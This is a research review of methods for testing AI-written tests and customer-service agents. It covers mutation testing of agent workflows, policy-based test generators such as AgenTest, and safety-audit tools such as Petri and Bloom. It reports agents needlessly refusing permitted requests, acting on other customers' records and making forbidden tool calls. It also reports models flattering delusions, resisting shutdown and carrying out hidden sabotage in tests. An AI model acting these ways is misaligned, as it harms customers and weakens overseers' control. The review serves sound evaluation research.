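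Qi and colleagues gave a coding agent the requirement, the names of the relevant functions and a copy of the project without the code for the required behaviour. The agent had to write a test without running it against that code. The researchers then ran the test on the complete program and on its mutants. They counted a test as adequate only if it passed on the complete program and killed every mutant that the developers' own test killed.

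They compared eight combinations of coding agent, model and reasoning setting on 2,051 of the requirements. OpenAI's Codex running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote passing tests for the largest share of requirements, 82.8%, but adequate tests for only 33.8%. Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest share of adequate tests, 35.9%.

The standard is strict, because a generated test was inadequate if it missed even one of the mutants that the developers' test killed, and the developers' tests killed about 121 each on average. The passing tests from Codex with DeepSeek reproduced 91% of the kills on average. But when Qi and colleagues lowered the requirement to 95% of the kills, the share of adequate tests rose only to 53.9%. Of this combination's inadequate passing tests, 77.9% executed at least one of the mutated lines but still passed, because their checks were not sufficient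 to detect the fault.

The main cause was missing information in the requirements. In one project, a software kit for the Algorand blockchain, some requirements named a few fields of a reply, while the developers' tests compared the entire reply. Only 9 of the 320 passing tests for these requirements were adequate. When one of the researchers reworded 17 of these requirements to say that the whole reply had to match, the number of adequate tests from one model rose from 2 to 14. The airline's policy has the same problem, since it omits the rule that Alice may not change Bob's booking.

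A more expensive model did little to make up for an unclear requirement. Among the best-value combinations, paying four times as much per test raised the share of adequate tests by 6.1 percentage points, and spending more than that brought no measurable improvement. Some "inadequate" tests may have satisfied a narrower reading of the requirement, because the developers' test is only one interpretation of it. They are still a problem for a release decision, since they miss faults that the developers' tests catch.

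### Tests written from code that is already wrong

Tests written by models kill more mutants when the models can see the code, which is an advantage as long as the code is correct. In the experiment by Al-Ahmad and colleagues, the models' suites killed 90.2 to 96.2% of mutants, compared with 88.3% for suites written by people, but the suites ran on different sets of classes, so the figures are not directly comparable.

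*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example of a model writing a wrong test after reading buggy code. A Java function was supposed to treat the text "abc" as equal to the same text stored in a different kind of object, but the buggy version returned "false". The model wrote a test requiring "true" when it read the correct version and one requiring "false" when it read the buggy version. The second test passes on the buggy code and would fail if someone fixed the bug.

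Zhao and colleagues tested whether a test suite's coverage and mutation scores, which are easy to measure, predict its ability to detect real bugs, which is usually harder to measure. They used 318 Java functions with real bugs, each in a buggy and a repaired version. Eleven models wrote more than 100,000 tests, some from the buggy versions and some from the repaired ones. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the buggy one.

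For tests written from repaired code, branch coverage and the plain mutation score both predicted bug detection well across models, each with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. With only 13 points, one for each model or reasoning setting, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.96. Among suites from the same model, both correlations were weak. A team could reasonably use these scores to choose a model for writing tests, but they would be of little help in deciding which of that model's suites to trust.

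For tests written from buggy code, coverage was almost useless for predicting fault detection, even when comparing models. Mutation testing doesn't apply to these tests because it requires tests that pass on the existing code, and a test that exposes the bug fails on that code.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) shows by experiment how much is lost at this point. The experiment separates two steps that a test has to get right. First, the test's input has to trigger the fault, meaning that the faulty program gives a different answer from a correct one. Then its assertion, the line that states the expected answer, has to reject the wrong answer. A test that triggers the fault without detecting it is like one that finds the extra bag on Bob's booking and marks it as correct.

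Five models wrote 233,300 solutions to short Python tasks, and comparison with reference solutions showed that 73,785 were faulty. Hamidi and colleagues kept 6,066 of the hardest to detect, where at most a quarter of the available tests could reveal the fault. They then had a model write tests from the faulty code and assembled suites that matched the coverage or mutation score of the whole pool. The inputs in these suites triggered 32 to 39% of the faults, depending on the measure used to assemble the suites, but the assertions detected about 1 to 2%.

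These percentages would be higher for a typical bug. The researchers discarded 43,272 easy faults, and they showed the test writer the faulty code. They also tried hiding the code and asking for new assertions based on the task description. For the suites assembled by mutation score, this raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and to 28.6% in the best case. The published rates for the coverage-based suites didn't change, although new assertions should have affected those suites too. The improvement is still too small to make the assertions dependable without a person checking them.

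Sion and April tested a related remedy: having someone other than the code's author write the tests. They planted 46 faults in three small services. Tests written by a model in a fresh conversation, without access to the first model's work, caught more of the faults than tests written by the model that had built the services. Using a model from a different company as the verifier did not improve detection further. The fresh verifier occasionally expected the wrong answer, but it also found ambiguities in the specification that would have needed resolving eventually.

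### Tests that coding agents write while they work

Coding agents also write tests for their own use while repairing code. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with six models from late 2025. How often a model wrote tests had little to do with how many problems it solved. GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

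Models differ in many ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions while keeping the model the same. When asked to write new tests, GPT-5.2 did so for almost every problem. It solved 359 problems both with and without this instruction, though 27 of the solved problems differed. When asked not to write new test files, Kimi solved 13 fewer problems and read 49% fewer tokens. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, given the same instruction, solved 9 fewer problems and read 33% fewer tokens.

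None of these changes in the number of solved problems was statistically significant, but the tests may still have been useful. For Kimi, the 95% interval for working without new test files runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 better, which includes losses large enough to matter. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests. The small effect may be explained by what the new files contained. In the problems that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files had about four statements that printed a value for every one that checked a value. The agent was mostly looking at what the program did, which is a sensible way to find a bug but leaves few checks that could support a release.

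### Planting faults in a workflow of agents

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applies mutation testing to agents, as Bhardwaj does in AgentAssay. It focuses on workflows, in which a group of agents pass a conversation among themselves. A workflow's definition lists the agents, their instructions, the tools each may and must not use, and the other agents each may hand over to. A small edit to this definition can do a lot of damage without causing an obvious error.

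They defined 14 kinds of planted fault:

| Part of the workflow | Planted faults |
|---|---|
| Delegation | Remove, redirect, reverse or add a handover |
| Tool access | Remove a permitted tool, substitute another, rename it, or make it return errors or malformed data |
| Restrictions | Permit a forbidden tool, forbid a permitted one, or delete a restriction without granting permission |
| Agents and instructions | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, or clear one agent's instructions |

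With an ordinary program, one failed test is enough to detect a mutant. An agent can act differently on each run without any fault, so Kahani and Bagherzadeh used three criteria to decide which differences count. The structural criterion compares the tools the agents called, the handovers they made and any attempts to use forbidden tools. The outcome criterion compares the order of the workflow's steps and whether it completed the task or refused. The safety criterion is met only by a successful call to a tool that the original definition forbids. They ran each test three times and counted a mutant as detected if at least two runs met the criterion.

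The experiment tested ten workflows built with OpenAI's toolkit for agents. It used 1,084 mutants and 29,601 runs. The researchers used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to run all the agents and write the users' requests. They compared four test suites. The first imitates a developer's quick checks and covers agents within two handovers of the start, along with their permitted tools. For each agent, the "task" suite has one test for reaching it and one for using one of its tools. The random suite is a tenth of all possible tests. The reference suite has 403 tests, one for every agent, permitted tool, handover and restriction.

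| Suite | Structural criterion | Outcome criterion | Safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Task | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best ordinary suite therefore missed more than a quarter of the coordination faults and 44% of the faults that let an agent make a forbidden call.

### One mutant from the customer-service workflow

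One of the ten workflows is a customer-service desk for an airline. A triage agent passes each customer to either an agent that answers common questions or one that changes seats. Only the seat agent may use the tool that updates a seat. If the question agent tries to call it, the system blocks the call.

The mutant differs from the original only in moving this tool from the question agent's forbidden list to its permitted list. An ordinary test might ask how many bags a passenger may bring. The triage agent hands the customer to the question agent, which looks up the answer and replies. The original and the mutant behave identically on this test, so the mutant survives.

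To detect this mutant, a test has to push the question agent towards the forbidden tool, for example by asking the agent to change a seat itself. In the original workflow, the agent reports that it may not use the tool. In the mutant, the call can go through, and the safety criterion records a forbidden call. The reference suite has such a test for every forbidden pair of agent and tool. The quick checks and the task suite have none, so they catch the mutant only when the question agent makes the call unprompted.

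The rule of two runs in three makes that less likely. Suppose an ordinary test leads to the forbidden call in one run out of five. The chance of seeing the call in at least two of three runs is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, while the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Because the original workflow blocks the call every time, a single successful call proves that something has changed, so a team that tests its own agents should count it.

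### How much the scores prove

The reference suite has a perfect score because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant only if one of the suite's relevant tests detected it. Under the structural criterion, this excluded 101 of the 1,084 mutants. If all of these count as misses, the reference suite scores 91% and the quick checks 65%. Some of the 101 may be equivalent mutants, so the fair figures probably lie between these percentages and the reported ones. Kahani and Bagherzadeh call the suite an upper bound and don't present its perfect score as a finding.

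The suite's advantage also comes partly from the experiment's design, because the suite has one test for each element of the definition and the mutants are changes to those same elements. It is also several times larger than the others, with 13 tests on the customer-service workflow compared with 5 in the task suite and about one in the random suite. Comparing the suites at the same number of runs would better show whether covering the structure is a good way to use those runs.

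Chance may inflate the structural and outcome scores, because an agent can change its route even when nobody has changed the workflow. If it departs from its usual route in one run out of five, then by the same arithmetic an unmodified copy has a 10% chance of counting as "detected" on each test. A larger suite has more chances to flag an unmodified copy. Running unmodified copies through the whole procedure as a control would show how many it flags, but the paper gives no such figure.

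Kahani and Bagherzadeh identify deleted restrictions as the hardest fault to detect, with ordinary suites catching 19 to 28% of them by the outcome criterion. By the paper's definition, deleting a restriction does not grant permission, and the agent still cannot use the tool, so these figures do not measure how often the suites catch an agent gaining a forbidden power. None of the 126 mutants of this kind produced a forbidden call, even with the reference suite. Parts of the paper contradict the definition by describing the deletion as if it did open the tool. The faults that do open a forbidden tool are permitting it outright and substituting it for a permitted one, and for these the relevant figures are the 40 to 56% under the safety criterion.

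For ordinary programs, researchers such as Zhao and colleagues can check mutation scores against real historical bugs. Kahani and Bagherzadeh based their fault types on agent code and problem reports, but they did not test whether suites that kill their mutants also catch real faults. That link is uncertain even for ordinary programs, since Hamidi and colleagues found that suites assembled to kill mutants triggered no more of the mistakes that models had made when writing code than suites assembled for coverage. Experiments on unmodified agents avoid this problem because the bugs are not planted, but the total number of bugs is then unknown, so researchers cannot calculate a detection rate.

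The catalogue of faults is also coarse. When the airline shortens its agent's instructions, it may drop one rule about comparing user ids. The closest planted fault removes all of an agent's instructions, and by the outcome criterion, the ordinary suites detected it in only 27 to 38% of the countable cases. A single missing rule would presumably be harder to detect unless a test targets it.

A team doesn't need to run the agents to detect that a tool has moved from the forbidden list to the permitted one. A short program can compare the old and new lists and report the difference without any model calls. Agent runs are more useful for finding faults that the lists cannot show, such as a lost instruction or a specified block that doesn't work in practice.

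## Experiments with tests generated from an agent's business rules

A business rule states what a company's agent must, may or must not do, such as "get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking". Companies write many of these rules down anyway, so they are a natural starting point for generating tests. In the experiments below, researchers turned such rules into conversations and used them to test agents with no deliberately added faults.

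### From a written procedure to a conversation

The simplest method is to show a model the procedure and ask for a conversation that follows it. To stop the model from inventing steps, Arcadinho, Aparício and Almeida (2024), in *Automated test generation to evaluate tool-augmented LLMs as conversational AI agents*, add two graphs between the procedure and the conversation. In one of their procedures, a customer whose order never arrived can cancel it or get a refund after giving a correct order number. GPT-4 first turns the procedure into a graph of the agent's steps, with a branch for each possible answer or tool result, such as "order found" and "order not found". It then turns that graph into a second one made of messages. At random points, the pipeline adds messages in which the customer changes the subject or tries to manipulate the agent. Finally, the pipeline samples paths through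 the graph, favouring steps that earlier paths missed, and GPT-4 writes each path out as a conversation.

Human reviewers accepted 192 of 217 of these conversations (88%), but only 34 of 50 (68%) when GPT-4 worked directly from the procedure. The comparison favors the graphs because the reviewers had already discarded faulty graphs. Adjusting for this lowers the 88% to about 79%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance because GPT-4 produced only 50 conversations directly from the procedure. A more certain benefit of the graphs is that a program can list their branches and identify those that no test has covered.

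The finished tests are fixed scripts. Each gives the agent a conversation up to some point and compares the agent's next step, a reply or tool call, with the script. GPT-4o got 88.9% of steps right but got every step right in only 14.1% of conversations. Some failures may be sensible replies that differed from the script, and Arcadinho and colleagues concede that their scoring may be too strict. Later generators mostly let the agent talk to a simulated user instead.

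### Combining rules, and checking the checks

A real request often involves several rules at once. *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) uses a model to list the rules in an agent's instructions, rate the difficulty of each, and score every pair from 1 to 10 for how likely the two are to come up in one conversation. The program picks a target difficulty and a first rule at random. It then adds rules until their difficulties add up to the target, choosing each new rule with a probability proportional to its score with the current one. If three candidates have scores of 8, 1 and 1, it chooses the first with a probability of 0.8. Choosing candidates with equal probability produced unrelated rules, and always taking the highest score produced rules all about the same thing.

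A model then writes a story around the chosen policies, with placeholders such as "user U1" and "order O1", and fills them with new database records. In one story, a simulated user plays Emma, who asks an online shop to change her address and, partway through, asks about her spouse Liam's order.

Levi and Kadar generated 1,000 scenarios for each of two fictional businesses from τ-bench, an airline and a shop, and tested six models. The models' success rates correlated with their rates on the hand-written tasks at 0.98 for the airline and 0.92 for the shop. The generated tests therefore rank models much as the hand-written ones do, although with six models the 95% interval for the shop's correlation runs from about 0.43 to 0.99. The correlations don't show that each test is correct. The pair scores are a model's guesses about what customers ask for together, and Levi and Kadar suggest taking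 them from real conversations in future.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a generated check may itself be wrong. From the same part of a company manual, a model separately writes a list of checks for a particular scenario and a "world model", which describes when the agent may use each tool and what the tool changes. The paper's example uses a manual for buying office hardware. If the warehouse has the requested monitor in stock, the checks require the agent to look up the inventory before assigning someone to fetch the monitor, and forbid a purchase order.

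An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas, then looks for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls on which the checks and the world model disagree. A sequence that passes every check but violates the world model suggests that the checks are too loose, while one that the world model allows but a single check rejects suggests that the check is too strict. A model proposes a repair and the solver searches again. After five rounds, any unresolved cases go to a person.

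Of 703 generated test cases, 285 passed validation. The solver proves only that the two descriptions agree up to 16 steps. If the model misread the manual the same way twice, the solver would find no conflict. Anand and colleagues read all the validated cases and found no shared misreading, but they don't claim to certify that the checks match the manual.

### How AgenTest collects its rules

IntellAgent and MANTRA both start from written rules. AgenTest, the tool by Quan and colleagues, also looks for unwritten ones, such as a rule that one user can't change another user's booking. It draws on three sources.

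The first is the tool definitions, which show which values a tool accepts. They sometimes also show which tool has to come first, because one tool needs a value that only another can supply. AgenTest drops such an ordering rule if the customer could supply the value directly, as with a reservation number.

In AgenTest, a model extracts rules from the agent's instructions and supports each one with a quotation. AgenTest then checks the passages that no rule quotes for rules the model missed. It also checks whether a rule applies more broadly than the surrounding passage suggests. For example, a confirmation rule in a section on changing flights may also apply to adding bags.

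The model uses its general knowledge to come up with unwritten rules. For each tool, it considers which values make sense, whether the record must exist and belong to the person asking, what has to happen first, and what the agent should tell the customer. It then considers several calls together, which can yield a rule against compensating a customer twice for the same incident. To filter out rules that don't fit the agent, the model has to name the database field, tool parameter or sentence that defines each condition in an unwritten rule, and a program checks that it exists. A rule that all passengers must be "eligible to travel" fails this filter because nothing in the airline's records defines that phrase.

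### The cancellation rule as a worked example

The airline's policy allows a customer to cancel a reservation under any of four conditions: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the reservation is in business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. If A, B and C stand for the first three conditions, I for having insurance and R for a reason that the insurance covers, then:

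permitted = A or B or C or (I and R)

prohibited = not A and not B and not C and (not I or not R)

AgenTest splits the rule into one case for each way of satisfying either line. Each case follows the Given-When-Then pattern, like the requirements in Req2Test-Bench, and the When is always "the customer asks to cancel".

| Given | Then |
|---|---|
| Booked within the last 24 hours | The agent may cancel |
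| The airline cancelled the flight | The agent may cancel |
| Business class | The agent may cancel |
| Insurance covers the reason | The agent may cancel |
| None of the first three, and no insurance | The agent must not cancel |
| None of the first three, and insurance that does not cover the reason | The agent must not cancel |

The prohibited cases come from negating the whole condition. A generator that negated only the part about insurance might pick a business-class reservation. The agent would be right to cancel it, but the test would wrongly report a fault.

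The permitted cases cannot catch needless refusals, because AgenTest does not treat permission as an obligation and records no violation when an agent declines something it was allowed to do. An agent that refused every cancellation would pass all six. A company that wants to catch these refusals has to change "may" to "must" in its policy.

AgenTest then sets up the starting situation. The last case in the table requires an insured economy reservation, more than 24 hours old, on a flight that is still going ahead. A model translates these requirements into conditions on database fields, and a program confirms that the fields exist before it finds or edits a record to match, as in Alice's test. The reason for cancelling is not in the database, so the simulated user has to state it in the conversation. The simulated user is not allowed to invent details, because an extra one could make a different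 rule apply.

In the first round, the simulated user makes the request plainly. In later rounds, AgenTest varies the customer's behavior using a library of 67 strategies, giving priority to those that have already exposed violations. For the cancellation rule, the customer might narrowly miss a condition, for instance by having booked 25 hours ago. Other strategies have the customer agree to a change before the agent has listed the details, supply a value that the agent should look up, assert something false, or keep making requests after the agent has transferred the conversation to a person. A model adapts the strategy to the case. A program then replays a correct sequence of tool calls on a fresh copy of the database to confirm that an agent can pass the test.

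AgenTest defines the checks before the run starts. To detect a prohibited cancellation, a program looks for a call to the cancellation tool. A judge decides whether a customer has clearly agreed to something. The judge must quote the trajectory, and a program verifies that the quotation appears there.

### What the tests found

Quan and colleagues tested AgenTest on the three agents of τ²-bench, which serve an airline, an online shop and a phone company. In the phone company's domain, the simulated user has tools as well as the agent, and can switch off airplane mode or reinsert a SIM card when the agent asks. Barres and colleagues generated this domain's tasks by combining small faults, each with a function that causes it, the steps that fix it and a check that it is gone. This produced 2,285 tasks, of which τ²-bench uses 114. A program confirms that each task stays unsolved until every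 fix is in place.

AgenTest mined 483 candidate rules from the three agents' instructions and tools. Merging duplicates and correcting omissions left 369, which it split into 551 refined rules like the six in the table. Human annotators judged 88.0% of the refined rules correct. AgenTest could build tests for 504 of them. The other 47 were 26 incorrect rules and 21 that needed a situation the database cannot represent.

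The agents used two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Each of the 504 tests ran three times with each model, once with a plain request and twice with a strategy, for 1,512 runs per model. Two of the researchers read every run, so the counts do not depend on the accuracy of AgenTest's oracle. Each broken refined rule counted once, no matter how many runs broke it.

| Method | Runs per model | Rules violated, DeepSeek | Rules violated, Qwen |
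|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench's own tasks | 278 | 5 | 8 |
| IntellAgent (airline and shop only) | about 1,020 | 20 | 41 |
| MANTRA | 660 | 6 | 12 |
| These three together | about 1,960 | 26 | 49 |
| AgenTest | 1,512 | 89 | 121 |

AgenTest also exposes more violated rules in the same number of runs. On DeepSeek, 278 of its runs chosen at random expose about 20 on average, compared with 5 for the test bed's own 278 tasks.

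Several features of the comparison favour AgenTest, though. Violations were counted against its own list of refined rules, so one underlying weakness, such as never comparing user ids, can count several times. IntellAgent's violations were repetitive by this measure, since the agent broke the same rule in 70 of the 93 confirmed cases on DeepSeek. That rule forbids stating information that neither the customer nor a tool has provided, and an airline might care more about this one frequent fault than about ten rare ones. MANTRA's set-up has no simulated user and tells the agent not to ask for confirmation, so it can't reveal a missing confirmation. The researchers also read all of AgenTest's runs but only the runs of the other methods that those methods' own oracles had flagged, so they would have missed any violations the oracles overlooked. These features probably account for some of AgenTest's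 lead, but not all of it.

The strategies made the biggest difference. Plain requests exposed 6 violated rules on DeepSeek, and adding the two rounds with strategies brought the total to 89. Those rounds had twice as many runs, but the share of runs with a violation also rose, from about 1% to about 11%. Choosing the strategies at random exposed 84, so the small advantage of remembering which had worked before could be luck. A team that tests only with customers who ask plainly could conclude that such an agent is almost free of faults.

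Even AgenTest's total is a lower bound. If an agent breaks a rule in a fifth of the conversations where the rule applies, three runs will show no violation about half the time. Finding no violations of the other 415 rules on DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that the agent follows them.

With either model, about 60% of the runs with a violation could not be detected from the final database. In roughly 40% of all runs with a violation, the agent did not change the database. In the other undetectable runs, it left the database in a state that a run without violations could also have produced, for example by adding a bag without waiting for confirmation.

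### When no document states the rule

Of the 89 rules that the DeepSeek agents broke, 45 appear in neither the instructions nor the tool definitions. The Qwen agents broke 121 rules, 44 of which appear in neither place.

| What the agent did wrong | DeepSeek: all (unwritten) | Qwen: all (unwritten) |
|---|---|---|
| Used an invalid or unsourced value in a tool call | 43 (31) | 46 (28) |
| Acted although a state, condition or limit forbade it | 13 (4) | 22 (5) |
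| Acted before a required confirmation or check | 12 (0) | 25 (0) |
| Acted on another customer's records | 9 (8) | 10 (9) |
| Transferred the customer at the wrong time, or acted after a transfer | 6 (2) | 10 (1) |
| Told the customer something unsupported, or left out something required | 6 (0) | 8 (1) |

Quan and colleagues regard these violations as defects of the agent as a whole, including its instructions and tools, because no business would accept an agent that changes a stranger's reservation. They agree, however, that nobody can expect an agent to follow a rule it never received. The fix may be a new sentence in the instructions or a stricter tool, with no change to the model.

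The objection is that the generator then sets the standard by which it judges the agent. A language model proposed the unwritten rules, and the researchers, not a business, confirmed them. The annotators accepted 80.6% of the refined rules that came from general knowledge, compared with 91.2% of those from the instructions and all of those from the tool definitions. One incorrect rule, for which AgenTest had no basis, refused addresses with a post-office box. Another forbade duplicate items in an exchange, although the shop's tool explicitly allows them. The annotators agreed closely with one another, which shows that they shared a view of how an airline ought to work, but they could not check that view with the airline because it is fictional.

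The defence is weaker for most of the unwritten rules than the example of the stranger's reservation suggests. Only 8 of the 45 on DeepSeek concern another customer's records, while 31 concern values in tool calls. Some of those 31 may be just as serious, but a company could reasonably consider others unimportant.

The dispute does not change which method found the most violated rules. Without any of the unwritten rules, AgenTest would still have found 44 on DeepSeek and 77 on Qwen, while the other methods found 26 and 49 with unwritten rules included.

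Writing a rule down may help agents follow it. Quan and colleagues found agents acting on other customers' records at the airline and the phone company, but not at the shop. The shop's instructions, which Barres and colleagues print in full, tell the agent to deny any request relating to another user. This is weak evidence, because the three agents also differ in other ways. Once a business has confirmed an unwritten rule about ownership, values or the order of calls, a program can enforce it inside the tool. In the tests with plain requests, 85% of AgenTest's checks were already simple programs of this sort.

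### Several goals in one conversation

The other methods found 20 violated rules on DeepSeek and 25 on Qwen that AgenTest missed. AgenTest had tested every one of these rules without detecting a violation. Most of the violations occurred in long conversations with several goals, for example when a customer booked a flight and also asked for compensation. AgenTest tests one rule at a time so that each violation can be traced to a single rule, but this means it doesn't detect violations that occur when one goal distracts the agent from another.

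Barres and colleagues saw a related pattern with two OpenAI models from 2025. The agent solved tasks less often when a phone customer had more separate faults, and it almost never solved tasks that required more than seven actions. Task length and the mixing of goals both play a part, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

Testing every combination is infeasible because 551 refined rules form 151,525 pairs. Quan and colleagues propose combining only rules that share tools. *EDGEGEN* (2026) enumerates combinations of policy rules and builds database records in which a request would violate them. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) generates requests involving policies that are each easy to follow alone, but whose combination can lead the model to follow one and fail to apply the other. Its test cases are also designed so that refusing the whole request is wrong whenever part of it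 is allowed. AgenTest's permitted cases do not detect this kind of failure.

### How simulated users differ from people

All the methods that hold a live conversation depend on the simulated user. Barres and colleagues had people read conversations from their test bed and count the simulated user's mistakes. They found 47 mistakes in 100 airline conversations, 20 in 50 shop conversations and 8 in 50 phone company conversations. Mistakes made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of these conversations, respectively. They argue that the phone company's simulated user made fewer mistakes because its tools and the state of its phone limit what it can say and do.

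A simulated customer's mistake can also help the agent, so *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test bed to Southeast Asian languages, labels serious errors by whether they helped or hindered it. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes simulated customers who give their phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test. The most common failure it found in simulated users hardly affects the agent's score, so a team that checks only the score won't notice it.

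A simulated user can also follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a real customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of the airline's and shop's tasks, and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o. The models also gave more details at once and complained less. Instructing one model to behave more like a person brought some of its habits closer to people's but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

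In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of model for the simulated user also changed the agent's success rate, by up to 9 percentage points on the shop's tasks. Compared with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, the simulated users made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They substituted least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

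The people in both studies were volunteers or paid participants acting out a task, so these comparisons did not involve real customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulated users and having people repeat a small, varied subset to check whether the conclusions hold.

AgenTest's simulated user did what the test required in 1,503 of 1,512 runs, so the intended situations did arise. These runs don't show whether real customers create those situations, because the researchers derived the 67 strategies from the structure of the rules, without using records of what customers do. An airline can't tell from the 89 violated rules whether a given violation will affect one conversation in ten or one in a million.

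### Other agents and stronger models

AgenTest's results come from three fictional companies in one test bed. Sierra, which maintains the test bed, has since corrected many of the original tasks after outside audits. It released the corrected version, τ³-Bench, in March 2026. The corrections could change how the test bed's own tasks perform in the comparison.

DeepSeek's agents violated 89 rules, and in 17 of those cases they tried to follow the written rule but got it wrong. The same was true of 45 of the 121 rules that Qwen's agents violated. Neither is a frontier model, and Quan and colleagues did not test an agent that ran on Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger model that wrote their test cases. Better models do well on the test bed's standard tasks. Sierra puts the score of text agents with reasoning at about 85%. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test bed, GLM-5.2 scored between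 82% and 98% depending on the company.

High scores like these are weak evidence that an agent follows its rules, since the standard tasks exposed only 5 of the rules that DeepSeek's agents broke. A stronger model will probably make fewer mistakes with written rules. It may also infer more of the unwritten ones, but it has no access to a policy that only the airline's staff know.

A company can find out by running the tests again. The refined rules depend only on the instructions and the tools, so they stay valid when the model changes. Barres and colleagues paid 14.5 cents per conversation in 2025 for an agent and a simulated user. At that price, 1,512 runs would cost about $220, excluding the cost of writing the test cases and checking the results.

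## Experiments with scenarios generated to expose unsafe behaviour

The methods in the last section start from rules, so a reader can point to the place in a trajectory where an agent broke one. Some of the behaviour that developers most want to catch is harder to locate, such as flattering users, encouraging a delusion or resisting a shutdown. These are dispositions, or tendencies that a model shows in some situations but not others, and to different degrees. For example, praising a customer's poem is a fault only if the model praises every poem.

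Testing for a disposition requires many situations that might bring it out and a way to score how strongly it appears. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its capabilities. The final state of a database seldom reveals such a propensity, so the oracle is usually a judge that reads the whole conversation. Nobody knows a model's true rate of flattery, for example, so researchers have to validate these tests indirectly.

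### Searching widely and measuring one behaviour

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that searches for many kinds of bad behaviour. It uses three models: an auditor, a judge and the target, which is the model under test. The auditor receives a short instruction, for example to find out whether the target will encourage a user who is having a manic episode. It then invents the user, writes the target's standing instructions, holds the conversation and makes up the results of any tool calls. If the target pushes back, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as unprompted flattery. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, lists more than 170 ready-made instructions and 38 dimensions.

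A search this wide can find behaviour that nobody thought to test for. The Decoder reported that models in these audits sometimes tried to expose "misconduct" that was explicitly harmless, such as discharging clean water into the ocean.

Rewinding, though, lets the auditor retry until something goes wrong, so the share of audits in which something goes wrong partly measures the auditor's persistence. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) therefore switched rewinding off, so that each audit produced a single conversation to score.

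In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a companion tool to Petri that generates many scenarios around one named behaviour and runs them without rewinding. They suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly separates fixed tests for known risks from adversarial audits that stress-test a model.

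Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company. That version also incorporates Bloom, now called Petri Bloom. Researchers sometimes combine the two. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Petrova and Burden drew scenarios from both tools and had people review each one before using it.

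### One behaviour from description to score

One of Bloom's published examples is delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs and makes them worse. The researcher describes this behaviour in a sentence or two and can add example conversations. Gupta and colleagues supplied two. Bloom then works in four stages.

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it shows itself and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
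2. **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios. Each specifies the situation, the user, the target's standing instructions and how the behaviour might appear. In one, the user might believe that they can talk to their pet by telepathy.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user, and the results of any tools, against the target. For this behaviour the conversation lasts up to five turns. It can end sooner if the model playing the user decides that the target has already shown the behaviour.
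4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. A target that gently says there is no evidence for telepathy would get a low score, while one that offers tips for a clearer signal would get a high one. Another model then writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10. A target that scored 6 in every run would have a rate of zero, so it helps to report the average score as well. The threshold also needs care in the current version, because Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a generated scoring guide with bands of 5 to 7 and 8 to 10, which means a score of 7 is no longer in the top band.

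Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations on each of 16 models. For delusional sycophancy, the elicitation rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi's rates were much higher, between 42% and 74%, on the other three behaviours, which were self-preservation, sabotage, and favouring itself when acting as a neutral judge.

Unlike the other tests, the sabotage test instructs the target to carry out a hidden harmful task. Gupta and colleagues say they were interested in the model's ability to do this, not its tendency to. A high rate on this test is therefore a poor measure of how often a model would sabotage anything unasked.

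### Ten deliberately altered models

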